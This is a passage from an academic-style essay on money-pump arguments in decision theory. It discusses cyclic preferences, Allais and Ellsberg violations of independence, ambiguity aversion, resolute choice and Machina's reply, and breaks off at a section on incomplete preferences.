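If he refuses all three offers, he keeps A for free. We can work out what he does by reasoning backward from the third offer, where he would take C because he prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get him C, and since he prefers B to C, he would accept B. Refusing the first offer would then get him B. He prefers A− to B, so he accepts the first offer and pays the dean $20 for a contract he already has.

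He makes one payment and one trade, so he has no series of trades whose values he could add up. At each step he compares two complete outcomes, as Schick thinks he should. The argument doesn't use Schick's premise about additivity over time.

Gustafsson accepts that paying is rational given the professor's preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves. The professor can't keep A for free only because he would later exchange it, and he would do that only because his preferences are cyclic. This answers a possible objection, that the professor never really had the option of keeping A because he couldn't rely on himself to refuse the later offers.

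This pump does not work on the shoe dealer from the earlier sections, because his preferences over whole stocks contain no cycle. It works only on agents that cannot rank complete outcomes consistently, and an agent can value goods in combination and still rank outcomes consistently.

### What the pump uses instead

The argument still relies on backward induction, but only in a limited form. In the Upfront Money Pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the decision problem. We need only assume that the professor remains rational, and trusts himself to remain so, as long as he has made no irrational choice. We need no assumption about what he would do after one. Suppose it were rational to refuse both the first and second offers. He would then trust himself to take C at the third, but he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would not have been rational. So if it is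 rational to refuse the first offer, he will accept B at the second. But he prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer isn't rational either.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended a different policy, self-regulation. An agent that follows it avoids, where it can, any choice that may lead to an outcome it would not have picked from the full list. The professor would not pick A− from a list that also contains A, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the proof above still applies to him, and adds a pump designed for such agents. Suppose the professor holds a ticket that gives him A, B or C with equal chances. He can make a small payment now and keep the ticket. If he refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer to exchange A for C, B for A or C for B, for twice the payment. The professor would accept any of these offers. Refusing now therefore gives him equal chances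 of the three contracts with two payments deducted. He prefers to pay now, which gives him the same chances with only one payment deducted. He would not have picked either of these outcomes from the full list, so self-regulation doesn't require him to avoid one rather than the other.

This last pump compares lotteries, so it needs a premise about them. If two lotteries give the same contracts with the same chances, but one gives every contract on worse terms, the agent must prefer the other. Agents that maximize rank-dependent utility also satisfy this premise, so it does not assume a sum over states.

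The money pump depends on decision-tree separability at the later offers. When the professor considers exchanging A for C, it must not matter to him that he has already refused to pay for A. If he could resolve at the start to refuse every offer and stick to it, he would leave with A and all his money. Whether a rational agent can do this matters even more for the money pump against violations of independence.

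### Describing the outcomes

Another way out, which Schick also suggested, is to describe the outcomes more finely. The professor may prefer A− to B, and yet prefer B to having A− when he could have kept A. He would then refuse the first offer.

Sometimes a finer description is plainly right. In an example Levy takes from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains, but not when he could be in Rome. If we treat staying at home as two different outcomes, one cowardly and one not, the cycle disappears. But if we were always allowed to do this, no pattern of choices would count as cyclic, and the requirement that preferences be acyclic would rule nothing out. Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly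 when rationality requires indifference between them. Rationality permits Maurice to care about cowardice, so his two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. Gustafsson holds that it doesn't permit the professor to care whether he could have kept A, once we have taken into account everything else he cares about. One could reject this substantive claim about rationality without making a mistake about how trades add up.

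An agent might instead have preferences over complete histories of the world. A forum discussion, *a confusion about preference orderings*, suggests that pragmatic arguments such as money pumps then no longer apply. This is true of the standard pump, because a professor who has traded all the way round the cycle has a different history from one who never traded. But the Upfront Money Pump doesn't bring him back to an earlier outcome. Its tree ends in four different histories, and he still pays if his preferences among them form a cycle. Describing outcomes as histories helps him only if it shows that his preferences were not cyclic.

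Gustafsson has also offered an argument without any trades. The professor chooses one of the three contracts. Whichever he takes, he prefers another to it, so no choice satisfies him. This argument doesn't require adding values, because he receives only one contract. Levy objects that preferences between two contracts do not determine what he prefers when all three are available. He might prefer C to A when those are the only options and still be content with A when B is also available. The Upfront Money Pump is less open to this objection, since backward induction reduces each of his decisions to a choice between two outcomes.

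### Does a souring presuppose separability?

The contract with $20 deducted is a souring of A: it is worse in one respect that the professor cares about and the same in all others. The pump needs a souring that he still prefers to B. Gustafsson calls the general assumption Unidimensional Continuity of Preference:

If an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some souring of X to Y.

His reason is that anyone who prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, however small. Without this assumption, an agent could avoid every pump by never paying for anything.

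Some agents with cyclic preferences violate the continuity assumption. Suppose a customer cares about money above all, and when the money is equal she prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry, and strawberry to vanilla. She will trade around the cycle for free any number of times, but she won't pay a cent to do so. A trader can extract nothing from her unless there is something she cares about less than flavour. Her preferences resemble the hospital's lexicographic ordering of lives and costs, which violated the Archimedean condition. So without a continuity assumption, the pump does not establish that cycles are irrational, although the assumption concerns only a loss in one respect and does not involve probabilities.

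The assumption also fails if an agent cares only about things that come in whole units, such as cents, and its preference for X over Y is worth less than one unit. Gustafsson therefore replaces the certain payment with a small chance of having to make it. The trader then gains only with some probability, but still risks nothing. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that arbitrarily low probabilities need not exist either, because a trader who offers a lottery must have some physical method of producing an event with the right probability. This objection does little to weaken Gustafsson's argument, since he asks only whether an agent would pay in some possible situation, however unlikely. But it matters to anyone who predicts that an agent with cyclic preferences will lose something in practice, because the agent loses nothing if the margin of its preference is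 too small for any feasible offer.

The idea of a souring doesn't assume that money is separable from everything else. Coordinate independence for contracts and money would require the professor to prefer more money to less whatever his contract, and to rank the contracts the same way however much money he had. The Upfront Money Pump requires neither of these in general. It requires him to prefer more money to less when he has contract A. As an assistant professor he could be indifferent to $20, or even glad to be rid of it, because the dean never asks him to pay for C. A loss in any other respect he cares about would work as well as a loss of money. Since the dean can start the pump at any point in the circle, only one of the three contracts needs a suitable souring. This is a weak assumption about one comparison, and it is far from implying an additive representation.

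A stronger form of separability appears in a pump that does without backward induction. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, imagines a customer called Jones who has one pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her three exchanges, and will make each offer whatever she does about the others:

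1. A pint of vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry
2. A pint of strawberry for a pint of chocolate
3. A pint of chocolate for a pint of vanilla

If she accepts all three, she has one pint of each flavour again and less money. If she refuses only the first, she has two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. But she would rather have accepted the first too, because she prefers strawberry to vanilla by more than the payment. By the same reasoning, accepting each of the three exchanges is better than refusing it, whatever she expects to do later.

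This requires her preference between two pints to stay the same whatever other ice cream she has. Dougherty acknowledges this limitation, and gives the example of Smith, whose preferences are cyclic when he has one pint but transitive when he has two or more. The pump fails against Smith. We can see how much work the assumption does by comparing four of Jones's possible holdings:

| Exchanges accepted | Vanilla | Strawberry | Chocolate | Money |
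|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | less |
| Second and third | 2 | 0 | 1 | same |
| Third only | 2 | 1 | 0 | same |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | same |

Jones prefers each row to the one below it, because we can cancel the pints that the two rows have in common and compare what remains. The last row is the first with her money back, so she also prefers the last to the first. Her preferences over single pints become a cycle over whole holdings only because she cancels in this way. Coordinate independence allows this, but the shoe dealer would reject that cancellation. Dougherty also has to assume that accepting one offer doesn't cause Jones to accept or refuse another. If refusing the first exchange would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it.

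### Larger losses

The professor's $20 payment is enough for Gustafsson, because he takes a payment of any size as a sign of irrationality. A prediction that agents will be under pressure to give up their cycles requires larger losses. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show how a longer version of the same pump can extract over a million dollars. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the first offer, which is A for $1,000,000.02. By backward induction, the agent accepts the first offer.

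There is still only one payment, so the agent isn't adding up prices. But however much A and B both cost, it must now still prefer A to B when A costs one cent more, and likewise for the other two preferences in the cycle. The professor may well not meet this condition. After losing $3,000, he might need money so badly that he prefers the higher salary in every comparison, and his preferences would no longer be cyclic. The dean could then start the series with a payment of a little under $3,000, but he couldn't get more.

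For an agent without cycles, this kind of robustness leads to a sum. Write (x, m) for having x and an amount of money m, and suppose that adding the same amount of money to two options never changes the preference between them. Choose some option x₀ as a baseline, and let v(x) be the amount of money that makes (x₀, v(x)) exactly as good as (x, 0). Solvability guarantees that there is such an amount. Adding m to both sides, (x, m) ties with (x₀, v(x) + m). If more money is always better, the agent therefore ranks every option by

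v(x) + m.

Economists call this quasilinear utility. The function v can combine goods in any way, so a pair of shoes can be worth more than the two shoes valued separately. But money adds to the rest at a constant rate, so the dollar value of an improvement doesn't depend on how rich the agent is.

### A trader's profit

In the economics of revealed preference, which infers preferences from purchases, money pumps and quasilinear utility are closely connected. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, consider a buyer who purchases goods on several dates at different prices. A trader supplies exactly what the buyer wants on each date, but acquires the same purchases in a different order. If x₁, …, xₙ are the buyer's purchases at prices p₁, …, pₙ, and y₁, …, yₙ are the same purchases in the trader's order, the trader's profit is

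p₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + pₙ(xₙ − yₙ).

With several goods, each term is the cost of one bundle minus the cost of another at that date's prices. The records contain a money pump if some order gives a positive profit. Lanier and colleagues restate and prove a known theorem that no such order exists exactly when a quasilinear utility function explains the purchases. Another equivalent condition is that a utility summed over the dates explains the purchases, with total spending as the only limit.

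This may look like proof that an agent must have additive utility to avoid exploitation. But suppose a household buys 1 kilo of flour at a price of $1, and 3 kilos a week later at a price of $2. The trader buys 3 kilos in the first week and 1 in the second, so the profit is

1 × (1 − 3) + 2 × (3 − 1) = 2.

No quasilinear utility function fits these purchases. If the household preferred 1 kilo to 3 at a price of $1, the extra 2 kilos were worth at most $2 to it. If it preferred 3 kilos to 1 at a price of $2, they were worth at least $4. But the household had only $1 to spend in the first week and $6 in the second, and it bought as much flour as it could. Any utility function that increases with the amount of flour explains both purchases.

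The trader has made $2 by buying 2 kilos at $1 and selling them at $2, but the household hasn't paid for something it could have kept for free. It could have saved $2 by buying 3 kilos in the first week and 1 in the second, but it did not have $3 in the first week, and it may have needed more flour in the second. The formula counts this as a money pump because it adds dollars from different weeks as if the household could move money freely between them, and treats a change in the timing of the purchases as no loss.

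Lanier and colleagues also give an example where the buyer's choices really do conflict. With loaves and eggs as the goods, it runs as follows:

| Prices | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf $1, egg $2 | 1 loaf, 2 eggs | $5 | $4 |
| Loaf $2, egg $1 | 2 loaves, 1 egg | $5 | $4 |

Each time, the buyer rejected the other bundle although it cost less. If more of each good is better, no utility function can explain this, whatever the budgets were. The trader makes $1 on each date, or $2 in all, the same profit as from the household that bought flour. So we can't tell from the size of the profit whether the buyer has inconsistent preferences or merely a changing budget. Some earlier measures count only trades that exploit violations of ordinary utility maximization, and the household would score zero on them.

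Lanier and colleagues prove that the trader's largest possible profit equals the smallest amount of quasilinear utility that the buyer could have wasted. For the household that amount is $2, but the household has no reason to accept quasilinear utility as the measure of what it wasted.

### Safe without being consistent

In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden asked what an agent's behaviour must be like if nobody can pump it. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps, which is a low standard because an agent can meet it by refusing every trade. They also defined a requirement called maximal opportunism, which is roughly that the agent doesn't pass up gains. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

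Someone with cyclic preferences can avoid losing money by following a simple rule. Suppose the professor keeps his cyclic preferences but never accepts a souring of a contract he has already held. In the standard pump he could exchange A for C and C for B, but he would refuse to pay to get A back. In the Upfront Money Pump he refuses the first offer and accepts B at the second. He never pays for something he could have kept for free, although his choices between pairs of contracts still form a cycle. He has to turn down A− at the first offer while expecting to get B, which he likes less than A−. Gustafsson would call that irrational, but the professor hasn't lost any money to the dean.

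Cubitt and Sugden then identified two further conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, imply that there is a choice function that fits an ordering of the options and satisfies the sure-thing principle. Invulnerability alone therefore implies neither a weak order nor coordinate independence across states, and anyone who wants to derive them from it has to defend further conditions on how the agent chooses.

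## Can a money pump establish independence without assuming it?

An agent that maximizes rank-dependent utility ranks lotteries by a single number, so its preferences contain no cycle for an exploiter to use. They can still violate VNM independence, as Allais preferences do. To make such an agent lose money, an exploiter has to let it learn something before it chooses, because its ranking of two lotteries can change when it learns that the ticket drawn is not one on which both pay the same.

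The agent from the Allais example has utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 for $0, $1m and $5m, and uses squared chances as weights. It faces a lottery with 100 tickets. If one of the first 89 comes up, the agent gets $1m. If one of the other 11 comes up, the agent learns this, but not which one, and chooses between $1m and a gamble that pays $5m on ten of those tickets and nothing on the other.

Before the draw, the plans to take the million and to gamble are options A and B of the Allais choices, worth 1 and 0.985, so the agent prefers the first. At the choice point, only 11 tickets are left, and the gamble offers a 10/11 chance of $5m. That chance is worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, against 1 for the million, so the agent gambles. Going from 100 tickets to 11 increases the value lost to the losing ticket from 0.02 to 0.17, but it increases the value added by the larger prize from 0.005 to 0.41.

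An agent with foresight knows all this at the start. Suppose someone offers, for a fee, to cancel the later choice and hand over $1m whichever ticket comes up. If $1m minus the fee has a utility of 0.99, the agent accepts, since it would otherwise end up with the gamble plan, which it values at 0.985. But it could have had the full $1m on every ticket by refusing the offer and taking the million at the choice point.

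*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), which adapts the tree from the economist Mark Machina, regards such payments as the more promising ground for calling Allais preferences irrational. The paper pairs this tree with a second one, in which the first 89 tickets pay nothing. An agent with Allais preferences that would take the million at the choice point has trouble only with the second tree. There it wants the gamble beforehand but foresees taking the million, so it would pay to bind itself to the gamble. The choice point looks the same in both trees, so a strict preference there conflicts with one of the two Allais preferences.

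A related problem arises even without a fee. Suppose the agent can either choose before the draw or first hear, for free, whether one of the 89 tickets has come up. If it hears the news, it will end up with the gamble plan. It would rather not hear, because by choosing at once it gets the safe plan, which it prefers. Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that every violation of VNM independence leads to some refusal of this kind. An expected utility maximizer never has such a reason to refuse free information, provided the news changes nothing else it cares about.

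### From one tree to an axiom

*Money-Pump Arguments* has a general version of the tree. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a lottery that gives Y with probability p, and Z otherwise, to the same lottery with X in place of Y. In the Allais tree, X is the gamble, Y and Z are both $1m, and p is 0.11. The agent holds the lottery with Y, and the exploiter makes up to two offers:

1. Pay a little now and keep the lottery, with no further offers.
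2. If the agent refused and the lottery yields Y, exchange Y for X.

The agent would accept the second offer, because it prefers X to Y. So if it refuses the first offer, it in effect swaps its lottery for the lottery with X, and it likes that lottery less. It will therefore accept the first offer and pay the fee, if the fee is small enough.

The pump needs only one general premise about preferences, the same continuity assumption about sourings as the pump against cycles. The other four premises concern choice. Two are that the agent uses backward induction, in the limited form that the Upfront Money Pump required, and that decision-tree separability holds at the second offer. The other two are that it is irrational to pay for something one could have kept by refusing every offer, and that preferences that force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all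 situations.

These premises rule out only a complete reversal, in which the agent prefers X to Y but prefers the lottery with Y to the lottery with X. The independence axiom also rules out indifference between the two lotteries. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) gives a theory that allows this indifference. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and a lottery is worth its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that is negative. An agent that follows this theory prefers a good outcome to a neutral one. But if we mix each with an equal chance of a cancelling outcome, both lotteries are worth zero and the agent is indifferent. The agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity and never reverse, but the agent doesn't maximize expected utility.

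Closing this gap takes more premises. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the lottery with X and the lottery with Y. We can sour X so slightly that the agent still prefers it to Y. If this also makes the lottery with X worse, the agent now prefers the lottery with Y, and the pump works. This step requires Gustafsson to assume completeness, transitivity, and the dominance principle that souring one possible result of a lottery makes the whole lottery worse. That principle is the part of VNM independence that covers an option and its soured version, so the argument for the full axiom assumes part of it. This doesn't beg the question against rank-dependent agents, who accept the principle because they always prefer better chances of better outcomes.

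The Allais preferences on their own don't violate even the weaker condition, because they leave open what the agent prefers at the choice point. For this reason Gustafsson has a separate pump, a generalization of an argument that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave in 1968. It begins with a coin toss. On heads, the agent gets the option that pays $1m on 11 tickets and nothing on the rest. On tails, it gets the option that pays $1m on 89 tickets, $5m on ten and nothing on one. After the toss but before the draw, the exploiter offers to exchange either option, for a fee, for the one that the agent prefers in the Allais choices:

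| Coin | The agent holds | The exploiter offers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $1m on 11 tickets | $5m on 10 tickets |
| Tails | $1m on 89 tickets, $5m on 10 | $1m on all 100 tickets |

The agent would accept both exchanges. But before the toss, its overall chances are the same with or without the exchanges: 50% for $1m, 5% for $5m and 45% for nothing. The agent foresees that it will pay for a useless exchange, so it pays a smaller fee at the start to prevent the offers.

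This argument doesn't depend on what the agent would choose after ruling out some tickets. It uses only comparisons between complete lotteries over 100 tickets, plus one between two lotteries with the same chances and different fees. A rank-dependent agent accepts all of these comparisons. But it can object that its preference if the coin lands heads might depend on what it would have had if the coin had landed tails. Decision-tree separability forbids that dependence.

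### Ambiguity and the matching coin

A different kind of agent violates the sure-thing principle because it dislikes not knowing the chances. Suppose you need an operation that will either cure you or kill you. One procedure has a well-established success rate of 50%. Two others are new, and you know only that exactly one of them would work for you. An agent that prefers the established procedure to each of the new ones is ambiguity-averse. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that such an agent will pay for what it could have kept for free.

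The following example is based on one that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. An agent can bet on heads, tails, red or black, and each bet pays $100 if it wins. The agent prefers betting on heads to betting on red, and prefers betting on tails to black. No probabilities fit both preferences, because if heads is more likely than red, tails must be less likely than black.

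The argument turns on whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches red and tails matches black:

| Bet | Heads, red (match) | Tails, black (match) | Heads, black (no match) | Tails, red (no match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Tails | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Under the main premise, Learning Elimination, an agent that has learned something bases its preference between two acts only on their outcomes in the states it hasn't ruled out. If you learn that the winning number in a raffle is 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets without considering what they would have paid if the number were 6. Elga and Gustafsson also assume that the agent's preferences form a weak order before and after any news, and that news doesn't change its ranking of outcomes.

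Suppose the agent learns that the coin and the ball match. A bet on heads now pays the same as a bet on red, so the agent is indifferent between them. The same holds for bets on tails and black. Suppose instead the agent learns that they don't match. By completeness, one of two things is then true.

1. It ranks red at least as high as heads. At the start it preferred heads to red. Whatever it learns, it will no longer prefer heads.
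2. It prefers heads to red. Without a match, black pays exactly when heads does, and tails exactly when red does, so it also prefers black to tails. At the start it preferred tails to black. Whatever it learns, it will no longer prefer tails.

Either way, the agent has a preference that it knows it will lose, whichever answer it gets. (Learning Elimination applies only to news the agent doesn't treat as negligible, but neither answer can be negligible. If a mismatch were, the agent would be indifferent between heads and red from the start. If a match were, heads would tie with black and red with tails, and its two preferences would form a cycle.)

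Suppose, for example, that the agent thinks the chance of red is between 30% and 70%, and values a bet by its lowest expected payoff in that range. A bet on heads is worth $50 to the agent, and a bet on red is worth $30. If the chance of red is r, the chance of heads becomes r after a match and 1 − r after a mismatch. Either way, it could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so the value of the bet on heads falls from $50 to $30 whichever result the agent learns.

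Now for the pump. The agent holds a bet on heads with $1 deducted, which is worth $49.

1. It can pay another $1 to keep this bet, with no news and no further offers.
2. If it refuses, it learns whether the coin and the ball match, and can then exchange its bet for a bet on red.

After either piece of news, the agent values its own bet at $29 and a bet on red at $30, so it would make the exchange. The initial deduction breaks the tie. If the agent refuses the first offer, it will therefore end up with the bet on red, which it values at $30 at the start. It values keeping its own bet with $2 deducted at $48, so it pays, though it could have kept a bet worth $49 without paying.

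An agent that doesn't look ahead loses money in a different way. Suppose it starts with a bet on red plus a $1 bonus, worth $31 to it. It trades this for a bet on heads minus $1, worth $49 to it. After the news, it trades that for a bet on red without the bonus, which leaves it $1 worse off than when it started.

Elga and Gustafsson assume less than their predecessors did. They don't specify how an agent should represent uncertain beliefs, so their argument would also apply to theories that nobody has yet proposed. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton's 1993 argument assumed P4, Savage's condition about stakes, and Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 argument required backward induction even after irrational choices. The new argument excludes agents who use ambiguity only to break ties, because they won't pay even a cent to avoid it.

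The second half of the argument also applies to the agent with Allais preferences, even though this agent knows all the chances and so isn't ambiguity-averse. It prefers $1m for certain to the gamble plan. If it learns that one of the 89 tickets has come up, it is indifferent between the two plans, and if it learns that none of them has, it prefers to gamble. Again, the agent loses its original preference whichever answer it gets, so the same pair of trees makes it pay, whether or not it looks ahead.

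### Where did the separability go?

Learning Elimination constrains only an agent's preferences after it learns something, whereas the sure-thing principle constrains its preferences beforehand. Rank-dependent agents can satisfy Learning Elimination while violating the sure-thing principle, as the agent in the Allais tree did when it ignored the 89 tickets and recalculated with the other 11. Elga and Gustafsson point out that assuming the sure-thing principle would have been useless against people who take Ellsberg's urns as a counterexample to it.

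But Learning Elimination comes close to the sure-thing principle if we also forbid preferences that the agent would lose whichever answer it received. Suppose two acts pay the same unless some event E occurs, and the agent prefers the first. It would be indifferent on learning that E hasn't occurred, so it must prefer the first act on learning that E has. Now change what both acts pay outside E, keeping them equal there. By Learning Elimination, the agent would still prefer the first act on learning E, and it would still be indifferent on learning the opposite. So it can't prefer the second changed act before learning the answer, because it would lose that preference either way. This is the sure-thing principle, except that a strict preference may weaken to indifference.

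So there are two assumptions, a separability condition that applies after the news and a link between earlier and later preferences. The economist Peter Hammond made both in 1988 under the name of consequentialism. As *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* reconstructs his argument, an agent must act at each choice point on its preferences among the prospects it still has, and its behaviour over the whole tree must match what it would have chosen if it had settled everything in advance. In the general tree above, the first condition means that the agent takes X over Y at the choice point exactly when it prefers X to Y. The second means that it takes X exactly when it would have planned to, which is when it prefers the lottery with X to the lottery with Y. Together they imply that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers the lottery with X to the lottery with Y, which is VNM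 independence.

Hammond's two requirements imply the independence axiom almost immediately, without relying on anyone suffering a loss. This makes the argument elegant but not very persuasive to anyone with Allais preferences. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, still uses consistency across all finite decision trees. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticizes his argument and replaces it with a version of a Dutch book over time.

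Money pumps improve on Hammond's argument by giving a reason for the second requirement. An agent whose later choices depart from its earlier preferences will pay to prevent them. In his own argument about information, Wakker did not assume that an agent approves in advance of the choices it foresees. He wrote that this assumption is more or less equivalent to independence, so the argument would have lost all its force if he had made it. Even so, he conceded that readers might find his reasoning circular.

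The first requirement, decision-tree separability, gets no such support, because every pump in this section uses it and none penalizes an agent that lacks it. Whether the pumps beg the question therefore depends on how good the reasons for separability are. The raffle example gives some reason to accept it that doesn't depend on expected utility, and many people who reject the sure-thing principle accept Learning Elimination. The pumps have force against these people, but none against someone who rejects both principles.

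### Paying and not minding

One can resist the argument by accepting that the agent would behave as predicted but denying that this is a fault. According to Wakker, Allais thought that the whole range of possible results may matter before a draw and stop mattering after it. An agent that agrees will pay to restrict its own later choices. On the view that *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* attributes to Seidenfeld, this is not irrational, because the agent knew that it would not take the free million, so the million was never really available.

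This is a good defence in some ordinary cases. Someone who expects to crave biscuits this evening may pay a neighbour to lock them away, although she could leave them alone for free. She may be maximizing expected utility at every moment while her tastes change. Gustafsson, and Elga and Gustafsson, exclude this case by holding the agent's preferences over outcomes fixed. The agent in the Allais tree likes money just as much after the draw as before. Only its information has changed, and it foresaw both things it might learn.

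On this response, therefore, paying for what one could have kept is not always irrational. But the agent's earlier and later choices remain in conflict, which leads it to pay fees and refuse free information. An agent that often faced such decision trees would have a practical reason to change, even if no single payment was a mistake.

### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected the first of Hammond's requirements instead. A risk that an agent has already borne may still be relevant to what the agent should do next, even if it didn't materialize. On this view, an agent at a choice point should keep comparing whole lotteries, including the branches that chance has ruled out.

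In the Allais tree, the agent then compares 1 with 0.985 at the choice point, just as it did at the start, and takes the million. In the second tree, where the 89 tickets pay nothing, it compares 0.0121 with 0.015 and gambles. It has kept both Allais preferences and has no reason to pay anybody. Nobody can pump such an agent, because at every choice point it carries out the plan it ranked highest at the start. That plan can't be a soured version of another available plan, since a rank-dependent agent always prefers a plan to its souring.

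Machina has an example in which it seems natural for closed branches to matter. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents it, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, because tossing is fairer. Suppose she tosses the coin and Abbie wins. If closed branches didn't matter, the mother would be back where she began, and she would keep tossing the coin. A sensible mother gives Abbie the treat, because Ben has had his chance.

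Bradley and Stefánsson connect this with ambiguity in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. They suggest that a half chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself, which would explain why people like to spread chances evenly, over children or over states of the world. The agent with the urn can likewise spread its chances by tossing a coin to choose between red and black. Whatever the urn contains, the agent then has exactly a half chance of winning, so the bet is worth $50 instead of $30. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds an ordinary bet on one colour, and if it ignores the past, it will want to toss again.

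The mother is a less clear case than the Allais agent, because one could say that giving Abbie the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. The mother then cares about something real in each outcome, and she needn't violate the sure-thing principle or decision-tree separability. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to describe such outcomes more finely or to give up a dominance principle. An agent that cares only about money can't redescribe the outcomes of the 89 tickets in this way. It has to hold that a million dollars is the right choice in one tree and the wrong choice in another, even though it faces the same tickets and prizes in both.

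Machina's policy also requires the agent to remember a lot. Suppose the chance of reaching the choice point was q instead of 11%, with $1m on all the other tickets. The plan to gamble is then worth

(1 − q/11)² + ½·(10q/11)²

which exceeds 1 when q is greater than 22/51, or about 43%. So the agent should gamble if it had at least an even chance of getting to the choice point, and take the million if it had a one in three chance. If it has forgotten the chance, it doesn't know what to do. The count also has to start somewhere. If the agent won its place in the lottery in an earlier raffle, then the raffle tickets that would have lost are closed branches too, and including them can change the answer. An agent that satisfies decision-tree separability needs to know only what lies ahead.

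### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that a rational agent can adopt a plan and stick to it, even if it would otherwise have chosen differently when the time came. Lara Buchak, who defends a form of rank-dependent utility as rational, has also appealed to this idea. Such a resolute agent makes the same choices as Machina's agent in both Allais trees. But while Machina's agent has no wish to gamble at the choice point after choosing the safe plan, a resolute agent may well prefer to gamble there if it had no plan to keep, which raises the question of why it doesn't act on that preference.

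*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six answers and rejects them all. One of them lets an agent keep to a plan only when it doesn't prefer to abandon it, so it is no help against a strict preference for gambling. Two others both say that the agent cares about keeping to its plan. That leaves four to consider:

| Why the agent takes the million | Premise it denies | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the plan against its own preference | An agent chooses what it prefers at the time | Choosing what one likes less, all things considered, is irrational |
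| Adopting the plan changed its preferences | Preferences stay fixed through the tree | If the agent must change its preferences to escape, the old ones were at fault |
| Adopting the plan made it unable to gamble | Both options remain open | Planners can still abandon their plans |
| It cares about keeping to the plan | Having a plan makes no difference to the outcomes | A past decision is no reason in itself |

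Gustafsson has a further objection to the second and third answers. Changing preferences or removing options at the start is an extra move that belongs in the tree. An exploiter can attach a cost to that move, and if the cost is high enough, the agent is back in the original pump. This objection is convincing for agents that have to do something to bind themselves, but less so for an agent that carries out plans as a matter of course, since it makes no separate move to charge for.

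The first answer is closest to McClennen's own view, as Rabinowicz reads him in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014). On this reading, McClennen sees the plan as a compromise from which the agent's earlier and later selves both gain, not as an order that the earlier self gives the later one. In the Allais tree, the earlier self avoids the fee, and the later self gets the full million instead of the million less the fee it would get without the plan. But the later self could do better still by gambling, which it values at 1.24. Gustafsson objects that the comparison with the fee was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer relevant at the choice point, where the fee is not one of the options. The agent can then only keep to the plan or get something it prefers.

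*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* turns this dispute into a dilemma for the money pump by asking which of an agent's attitudes define its ends. If its attitudes to lotteries do so in their own right, then the agent will gamble at the choice point and pay at the start, but it is pursuing its ends each time, so we can't accuse it of serving them badly. If only its attitudes to outcomes define its ends, and lotteries are merely means, then paying for a million it could have had for free clearly serves those ends badly. But in that case nothing obliges the agent to act on its attitude to the gamble at the choice point, and it can keep to the safe plan without acting against any of its ends.

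Gustafsson can answer that an agent's preferences are supposed to cover everything it cares about, so an agent that willingly keeps to the safe plan doesn't prefer the gamble at that point. This preserves the claim that agents choose what they prefer, but it makes the resolute agent much like Machina's. Its preference at the choice point now depends on branches it can no longer reach, and calling that irrational requires appealing to decision-tree separability again.

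Rabinowicz draws a more modest lesson from exploitation arguments in general. An exploiter can succeed only against an agent that settles each offer as it comes. An agent that made one decision for the whole tree would be safe as long as it preferred more to less, whatever its other preferences. So he reads the arguments as advising an agent to satisfy these constraints if it is going to decide things one at a time. He thinks the advice is more pressing for choices spread over time than for bets offered together, because it is hard to commit oneself far ahead and takes a lot of effort to consider every future choice at once. VNM independence is a worthwhile protection for an agent that can do neither, but an agent that can do both doesn't need it.

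## What if the agent's preferences are incomplete?

The agents that lost money in the last two sections could compare any two options, as completeness requires. The theorems about sums depend on completeness too. To put numbers on salaries, we needed the salary that exactly made up for five fewer days of holiday. Suppose the person finds 31 too low and 34 more than enough, but has no view about any salary in between. Then no salary exactly makes up for the lost holiday, so we can't start building the scale.

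The arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity in *Money-Pump Arguments* also depend on completeness. The argument against cyclic preferences doesn't, but it allows an agent to prefer A to B and B to C while having no view on how A compares with C. Gustafsson had already argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences.

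### Gaps and ties

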